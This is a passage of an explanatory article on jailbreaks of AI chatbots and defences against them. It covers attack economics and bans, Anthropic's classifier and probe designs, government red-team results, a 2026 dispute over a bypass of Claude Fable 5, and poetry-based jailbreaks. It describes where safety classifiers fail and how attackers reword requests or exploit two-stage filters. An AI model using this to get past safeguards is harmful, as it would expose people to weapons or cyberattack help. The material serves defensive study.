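| 0.01% | $200 | 199.5 | $2,195 |

Bans hardly affect an attack that works one time in ten, because the attacker usually succeeds long before the fiftieth flag. When success is rare, bans add about 20 cents to each two-cent attempt, which makes a success 11 times as expensive. Bans therefore work best alongside a model or filter that already stops most attempts. They also need good detection. If the operator flags only one failed attempt in five, the cost of a success at a 0.1% success rate falls from $215 to about $55.

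An average success rate can be misleading here too. Under the mixture that fits Opus 4.5, an attacker who will accept any target can switch to a new one after every attempt and will need about 21 attempts, or 43 cents at the same price. An attacker who needs one particular target will never succeed if it is among the 37% that never fall in the mixture, and otherwise will need 13 attempts on average. A scenario that survived 200 attempts may still be inexpensive to attack, because that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%, at which a success would cost $1.33 without bans.

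Banning users is a suitable defence against jailbreaks but not against prompt injections, where it would punish the victim. Anthropic points out that one hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it, so an attacker can make thousands of attempts by publishing a single page. Those attempts are far from independent, because an instruction that fails on one agent will probably fail on others running the same model. Bans can still interrupt an attacker who tests the instruction on the same company's service before publishing the page.

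Evidence on what real attackers pay is much thinner than evidence on how often their attacks work. At the illustrative price, the median successful search by Nasr and colleagues would have cost 26 to 92 cents, but it ran without any risk of a ban. The prizes in their contest came to $500 per challenge, but this isn't a wage, since most entrants probably went unpaid. The model also leaves out the work of inventing an attack, which for a universal jailbreak can take many hours of expert time but only has to be done once.

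Anthropic says repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, but its prompt-injection tests measure only whether attacks succeed. To put real numbers into the model, an operator would need to know what share of failed attempts its monitors flag, how many an attacker makes before the ban takes effect, and how often banned attackers return under another name. The operator's own logs should contain much of this. The price of a replacement account is harder to learn from inside the company, and it may fall as AI agents take over opening accounts. In a simulated social media campaign, Anthropic had its models find phone numbers and email addresses for new accounts and deal with bans. A version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training scored 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in the two scenarios. The scores cover the whole campaign, so they don't show how well it replaced the accounts it lost, and Anthropic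 judged that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction.

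## Constitutional Classifiers and the effort needed to defeat them

Someone who wants a chatbot's help to make a chemical weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions. Anthropic therefore designed its best-known defence, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that each get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in an area. A person without training can't check an answer and needs help at nearly every step, so a technique that works on one question in ten is of little use to them. A universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model with no safeguards.

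### From written rules to two classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English. The rules on chemical weapons permit explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted topics, the classifiers block too many harmless questions.

A language model without safety training then writes both permitted and forbidden questions, with answers. Other programs translate these examples, reword them or put them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic also adds harmless questions written by contractors. Because the rules determine the labels, the company doesn't have to wait for examples from real attackers, as the operators of spam filters did. When a new danger appears, it can change the rules and generate new training data.

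The examples train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, the second classifier estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. This lets users read the answer as it is produced, though checking only the finished answer would be easier. Because one high score anywhere ends the answer, and the system can't take back what a user has already read, the training shifts gradually from judging each score separately to judging the highest score so far.

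### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants knew how the system was built and had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

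None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. One seemed to, but only because a bug let the system keep sending text after the classifier had flagged it. By a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant got answers to six questions across all attempts. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which made it impractical to deploy.

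Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, was disappointed that the contest asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a technique that answered only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues had used a rough calculation to show why partial success matters less. If an attacker needs detailed answers for ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, they complete the process 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of answers. An attacker who can find the missing answers, four on average, in a textbook or from another chatbot has all ten.

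An improved version refused far less. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The share of real conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, or about 19 extra refusals, which is few enough that the increase could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Some of the synthetic attacks were designed to get past classifiers, but nobody had adjusted them to this version.

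From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic pointed out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Both points are fair, but investigating users helps only if the operator notices them in time.

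### Judging an answer together with its question

Further testing showed that the two classifiers shared a weakness, because an answer can look harmless until someone reads it next to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single "exchange classifier" that evaluates the question and answer together as the answer is generated.

Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, less than half as many per query. A technique counted as a serious weakness if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions and had taken an average of 27 hours each to find, by the red-teamers' own count. Only one technique did so against the new design, and it took 100 hours to find. The new design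 cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### Why two stages cost less

To cut that cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The first stage checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, so the average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second stages and e is the share that the first stage passes on. In one version, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The final version uses a probe, described below, which costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5%. The table sets the cost of the second stage at 1.

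| Design | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier reads everything | none | 1 | 1 |
| Small classifier first | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Probe first | almost 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

With a small classifier in front, the first stage accounts for 77% of the total computation. Passing on half as many exchanges would reduce the total by only 0.05, while a first stage that used no computation would reduce it by 0.33, which is why the probe helps so much. By the table's figures, switching to the probe cuts computation by a factor of about eight, the same factor Cunningham and colleagues report. The earlier move from the original exchange classifier to two stages saved less than the table suggests. It cut computation by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the two stages, compared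 with 2.3 in the table.

The first stage can also raise many false alarms, because the exchanges it flags are only checked again. Out of every million exchanges, the first-stage probe flags about 55,000 and the complete system refuses about 500.

The drawback is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second. Adding a layer that can block attacks by itself can only reduce the number that get through, but in this design both stages have to flag an attack to block it. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system stops 93%, slightly less than the second stage would stop alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

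### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model turns each token into thousands of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results, much as a naive Bayes spam filter adds up scores for words. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, or weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

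During training, the probe's score is averaged over 16 tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. In the final system, the second stage uses a weighted average of both scores.

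Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The 7,000 exchanges can't show whether this is true because nobody wrote them to fool this probe, so the red-team contests are better evidence.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Real traffic refused |
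|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper. The older design in the table already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture.

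Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours' work. None of their techniques got the system to answer all eight questions. One weakness is too few to rank the designs by, because even at the older design's rate, which predicts about four in 198,000 queries, there would be a more than 10% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, which is firmer evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. But experts working outside the bounty used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version that runs a small classifier first.

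### How probes improve with the model

Every new model needs a new probe, and until recently developers could find out how good it would be only by training it. In October 2026, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labelled examples. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of examples, one harmful and one harmless, the wrong way round, so guessing scores 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error levels off at a floor that depends on the model's size:

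E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions. For probes that judge whether statements are true, on a family of models called Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling of the model's size therefore cuts the floor by about 14%, and halving it takes a model about 23 times as large. With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B is 3,400. By this formula, a probe on a seven-billion-parameter model has an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with a million. On a model ten times as large, 10,000 labels are enough to reach 0.08. The same two laws held for six tasks, including spotting harmful requests inside jailbreaks, though the constants differed. Laws fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the error on the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

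This is good news for defenders, since the models most capable of helping with weapons should also be the easiest to monitor this way. However, Wu and Wei used fixed test sets, and their jailbreaks came mostly from public templates, so they didn't measure how much harder a better probe is to beat for an attacker who adapts to it. Their measure also averages over all possible thresholds, but an operator that refuses only one exchange in 2,000 works at one extreme of the ROC curve, where two probes with the same average error can perform very differently.

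### What the British government's testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

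They also recorded how long an expert needed. The table combines those results with figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team (Davies, 2025).

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
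| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row shows a 40-fold rise, which AISI attributes to extra layers of protection such as Anthropic's classifiers. But the two times measure different kinds of work. The tester found and applied an already public technique on the earlier model, but had to invent a new one for the later model. Part of the rise may therefore mean only that the later model's developer had blocked a known technique.

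The other rows show that protection is uneven. Companies have concentrated on biological weapons, where fewer legitimate users need the blocked information. More capable models were generally only slightly more resistant. In data from a public contest, capability explained about 10% of the variation in resistance, so AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company spends on defence.

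The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. In a 2026 test, its red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to The Decoder, the technique worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

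OpenAI has since added classifiers that read activations, beginning with GPT-5.6. It reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate can't be converted into hours of expert work, so it is unclear how much longer AISI would have needed to defeat Astra's safeguards.

### What seven hours of expert work buys

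Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and its biggest problem is that only the first attacker has to spend the time. If an expert's work is worth $200 an hour, a technique that takes seven hours to find costs $1,400. If 1,000 people use it, that comes to $1.40 each. AISI's ten-minute result illustrates this, because it relied on a technique someone else had already invented.

A shared technique stops being useful once the operator blocks it. Suppose an attacker needs T hours to find a technique, the operator blocks it L hours later, and the attacker then starts looking for the next one. The attacker has a working technique for L / (T + L) of the time. The times in this table are illustrative.

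| Time to find a technique | Closed after an hour | Closed after a day | Closed after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 86% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 7 hours | 13% | 77% | 96% |
| 70 hours | 1% | 26% | 71% |

A 40-fold rise in expert time removes most of the attacker's opportunities if the operator responds within an hour, but makes almost no difference if the operator takes a week. The table is too favourable to the defender in one respect, since attackers can look for the next technique while the first still works and keep several in reserve.

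Operators fix weaknesses that testers report. OpenAI says AISI gave it more than a dozen detailed reports, and that it used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to strengthen its monitoring. Criminals don't report their techniques, so the operator has to spot them in its traffic or find them in public. Posting a technique on a forum helps many other attackers but probably gets it blocked sooner. An attacker who keeps it private may use it for months, and a group planning a single attack has no reason to share. If that group has an expert, seven hours is one working day, but AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

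Downloadable models have no L, because the developer can't repair copies on other people's computers. Users can also switch off any separate classifier that comes with the model.

A count of expert hours also leaves out computing time. AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems in February 2026, according to AISI's list of its research. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. As such tools improve, experts can need fewer hours to beat a defence even if it stays the same. Davies says his team has become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress, so a defence that still takes seven hours to beat a year later has probably improved.

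A successful jailbreak can also be less useful to an attacker than it seems, because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4, which normally scores 74% on graduate-level science questions, scored 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks that had evaded the older classifiers. Defenders can't rely on this effect, since the techniques AISI found reduced the models' accuracy only slightly.

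AISI claims only that strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available. The cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so sooner or later somebody will release one without protection. Governments can use the delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare, for example by strengthening their defences against disease. An attack that takes seven hours of expert work to develop adds to this buffer only if few people learn the resulting technique or it soon stops working.

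## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that led the company to shut the model down worldwide. Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the controls as the first explicit US government limit on the release of a leading AI model. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify such a limit.

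### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend software. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers that look for requests about subjects such as hacking and biological weapons. When a classifier blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

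Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the company about the bypass. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that other companies' models worried him too. People familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that a source quoted by Politico said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. GeekWire reports that Axios counted at least five companies that had raised concerns, so Amazon's report may not have been the only one that influenced officials.

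On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the company says it had 90 minutes and no earlier warning, while officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking it to cooperate. The order, which arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time, covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published a log from a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute. His access ended at 9.59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the order.

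### The government's reasons

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the text published by Bloomberg (2026), Lutnick wrote that until further notice Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before making either model available abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. He warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, but didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic says officials described the bypass to it only verbally.

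David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a fuller explanation on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a much stronger reason to act, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

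Officials were also worried about Mythos before Fable 5 existed. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 approved to receive Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls. This may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, although the bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

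Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and some critics saw the order as punishment. Sacks denied a connection. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules cover the release of technology, but people who use Fable 5 receive its answers, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

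### How narrow the bypass was

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block ambiguous requests as well as dangerous ones. For example, a request to find vulnerabilities could come from a defender or an attacker. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets an answer only to a request in this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

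How much a jailbreak helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker could do without it.

| | Other available tools can do the same | Only the jailbroken model can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a few tasks | Little added danger | Serious for those tasks |
| Works on most tasks | Convenient, but little new ability | In effect, public access to the unguarded model |

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass Amazon found "narrow, non-universal" and said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company objected that recalling models for failures this small would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

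Anthropic's later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But all eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find the same vulnerabilities. If these results are right, keeping these particular answers from Chinese military intelligence would have achieved little.

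Several outside experts agreed that the finding was minor. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that the information was far from dangerous. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, argued in a passage Willison quoted that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that Anthropic couldn't block them without making the model worse at repairing software. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter to the government supporting Anthropic's position.

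These arguments don't fully answer the government's concern. An administration official told Axios that other models posed less risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of ability. Anthropic was comparing the answers Amazon had obtained, while the official was comparing what each model could do if its safeguards failed. The British testers' six-hour technique had worked on GPT-5.5 for every malicious cyber request in their test, but the government may have left that model alone because a universal jailbreak of it could still give an attacker less than one of Fable 5.

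Tests on weaker models can show that the answers in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but they can't rule out that the same method would get something more dangerous out of Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, a conclusion that rests largely on the company's own testing. Officials had good reason to want that conclusion checked, and perhaps to suspend Fable 5 briefly during the check. Their case for a long suspension was much weaker, because Anthropic had told them on the first day that GPT-5.5 could do the same work.

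### The repair and the terms of return

In mid-June, the press reported that officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The government eventually accepted less. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models.

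Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the few answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure comes from a static test of a technique that Anthropic already had. An attacker might do better by rewording the requests, and can keep trying even without rewording them.

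Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix was worth the extra false positives. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

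The repair may also provide limited protection. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A user may therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8. The classifier would be more useful if it also stopped related requests for which Fable 5's greater ability mattered, but Anthropic published no measurement of that.

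Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the agencies could test both before release. It agreed to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick based his decision of 30 June on commitments of this kind and reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet them or circumstances changed.

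### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Neither side had an agreed standard for deciding whether a bypass called for a shutdown, a repair or no action. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
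- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the result into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily somebody else can find or obtain the technique.

The overall score will depend heavily on how the individual scores are combined, which Anthropic's June outline leaves open. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3, and Amazon's bypass gets 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 3 for discoverability. The scores add up to 6 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, but their product is zero. Multiplying makes more sense here, because an easy, well-known technique does little harm if it gives attackers nothing new. But if the capability score were mistakenly set to zero, multiplying would hide a real danger.

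Publicity changes the scores too. Presumably few people knew how the bypass worked when Amazon reported it, but news articles had described it within three days of the shutdown. If it had been dangerous, the dispute would have helped attackers by publicizing it. Capability gain, however, can fall, because a jailbreak becomes less serious when other companies release models that can do the same things without a jailbreak.

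A developer has an interest in giving its own failures low scores, and a competitor or a hostile official may want higher ones. An independent tester should therefore assign the scores, with access to the model, the bypass and weaker models for comparison. Anthropic's promise of early government access could make this possible if the testers can finish before officials have to decide. In June the company had 90 minutes, according to its own side, and it published its full comparison 18 days after the order.

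### The cost of one reported bypass

The repair took at most those 18 days, which also include the negotiations. Anthropic didn't say when the new classifier was ready. A company can close a gap quickly by blocking everything near it, then spend longer learning which requests it can safely allow again. Anthropic appears to have done something like this, because it restored Fable 5 with more false refusals and promised to reduce them later.

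The shutdown stopped further use of the bypass on Fable 5 within hours, but it also stopped all legitimate use. The outage lasted about five times as long as the model had been available before it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Organisations that defend software lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although they had permission to use the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block.

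If governments made a habit of withdrawing models over minor bypasses, a rival company or a hostile state could deprive millions of people of a model by finding and publicising one narrow jailbreak. The government has not adopted such a rule. Its official's comparison with weaker models suggests a higher threshold, but the June order didn't state one.

Severe consequences could also discourage people from reporting bypasses. One Amazon engineer said employees joked that the company had "snitched". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. After the controls ended, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe cases, such as attackers using a jailbreak to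 cripple a power grid, it promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

The article *Anthropic* (2026), published in December on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, relayed a complaint from a researcher whom the news aggregator AInauten identifies as Dave Kuszmar. He said he had reported two bypasses to Anthropic and that the company had marked both "resolved", but one still worked on Claude when he tried it again with exactly the same prompts. He also said the company had not answered him. The article dates his original findings to July.

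The complaint is one person's account, told second-hand. It concerns a different bypass from Amazon's, so it is not evidence that the June repair of Fable 5 failed. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, lists this bypass as affecting models from several companies, including Anthropic. If Kuszmar is right, "resolved" meant only that Anthropic had closed the report. Rerunning old bypasses against every new model and classifier would be an easy way to catch such failures, because the company already has the prompts.

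## How free-form language differs from warheads and images

Rerunning an old bypass tests only the wordings a company already has, and anyone can reword a request. A twelve-word sentence with three acceptable choices for each word has 3^12, or 531,441, versions before anyone changes the word order or the language. Another version costs almost nothing, while another long-range missile costs about $20 million. In each case so far, though, there is something the attacker can't change.

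| Attack | What the attacker has to preserve | Cost of another version |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | It must fly, survive re-entry and explode | Millions of dollars, or much less for a decoy |
| Altered image in a laboratory test | Every pixel must stay close to the original | A little computing time |
| Re-uploaded video | People must still want to watch it | A few minutes of editing |
| Spam | Buyers must still understand the offer | Almost nothing |
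| Request to a chatbot | The model must understand it and give a usable answer | Almost nothing |

Text has no agreed equivalent of the limit on pixel changes that let image researchers compare defences. "Store it near the stove" and "Never store it near the stove" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while "We meet at noon" and "Our gathering starts midday" share no words and mean the same thing. A program can score how close two texts are in meaning, but it is also a classifier, and an attacker can look for texts it scores wrongly.

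*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to what counts as a failure. An image classifier fails when it labels a cat as a dog, so the altered picture must still show a cat, and a limit on pixel changes roughly ensures that. A chatbot that explains how to build a bomb has failed whatever the user typed, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to any original text.

### The same request in verse

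In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested how much the style of a request matters. They took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark and had a language model rewrite each one as a poem with the same aim. They sent each version once to each of 25 models from nine companies. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the companies and for all 25 models.

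| Company | Requests in prose | Requests in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Twenty poems that the researchers wrote by hand had a higher average success rate, 62%. The 1,200 converted requests are better evidence about style, because each can be compared with its prose version. But "style" here includes metaphor and imagery as well as rhythm, and the researchers did not test these separately.

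Bisconti and colleagues did not adapt the poems to particular models or try again after a refusal, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. But the three language models that judged the answers were told to count merely going along with a harmful request as unsafe, so an "unsafe" answer could be useless to an attacker. The researchers think their rates of unsafe answers are probably too low, although they note that such judges tend to find too much harm. They tested the models at their default settings, without the extra filters a company may add.

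The gaps between companies suggest that training can reduce this weakness considerably. But verse is only one way to rephrase a request. In a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, Piercosma Bisconti said an attacker could use nearly any style.

Smaller models sometimes resisted requests in verse better. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 6.1% of them, and its two smaller versions to 3.7% and 1.5%. This may be because a small model doesn't understand the metaphors well enough to work out what the poem is asking for. In a small filter, the same limitation would help the attacker, because the filter would pass a poem that the larger model behind it understands.

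### Why no filter can judge every program

A filter can perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases, but attackers can evade it by rewording, so operators want filters that judge meaning. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use Rice's theorem (1953) to argue that no filter can perfectly judge the meaning of computer programs, which language models routinely write.

No filter can read any program and always tell whether running it would delete the user's files. A program could run a calculation that leaves files alone and then delete the files. It would delete them only if the calculation finished, so a filter that always predicted the deletion could also tell whether any calculation will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that, which makes the question undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every question about what a program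 does, except those with the same answer for all programs.

The proof assumes programs of any length and a computer with unlimited memory. Real models stop after a certain number of words, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem "does not technically apply" to them. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only when the rule it enforces is decidable. If answers have a maximum length, the number of possible answers is finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle as a complete list of the forbidden ones. But for an undecidable rule, no single method can produce the right list for every maximum length.

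The theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate either. A filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes, but they may all be on texts that hardly anyone sends. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter stops everything forbidden and wrongly blocks fewer than, say, one answer in a million, but that doesn't mean anyone can find it.

A low average error rate also gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the errors. If one use in a million is by an attacker, the attacker gets through 1% of the time, and each success does $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 per use of the service, however well the filter works for everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who writes a rule about the meaning or effect of text should state an acceptable error rate and the kind of use and attacker it assumes.

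An operator can sometimes avoid judging the text. Nobody can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete files, but an operating system can stop the program when it tries to. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions perfectly if it can observe and stop every action. This helps with AI agents, which act through tools, but not when the text itself is dangerous, because a reader can act on it where there is no monitor.

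### Codes and harmless parts

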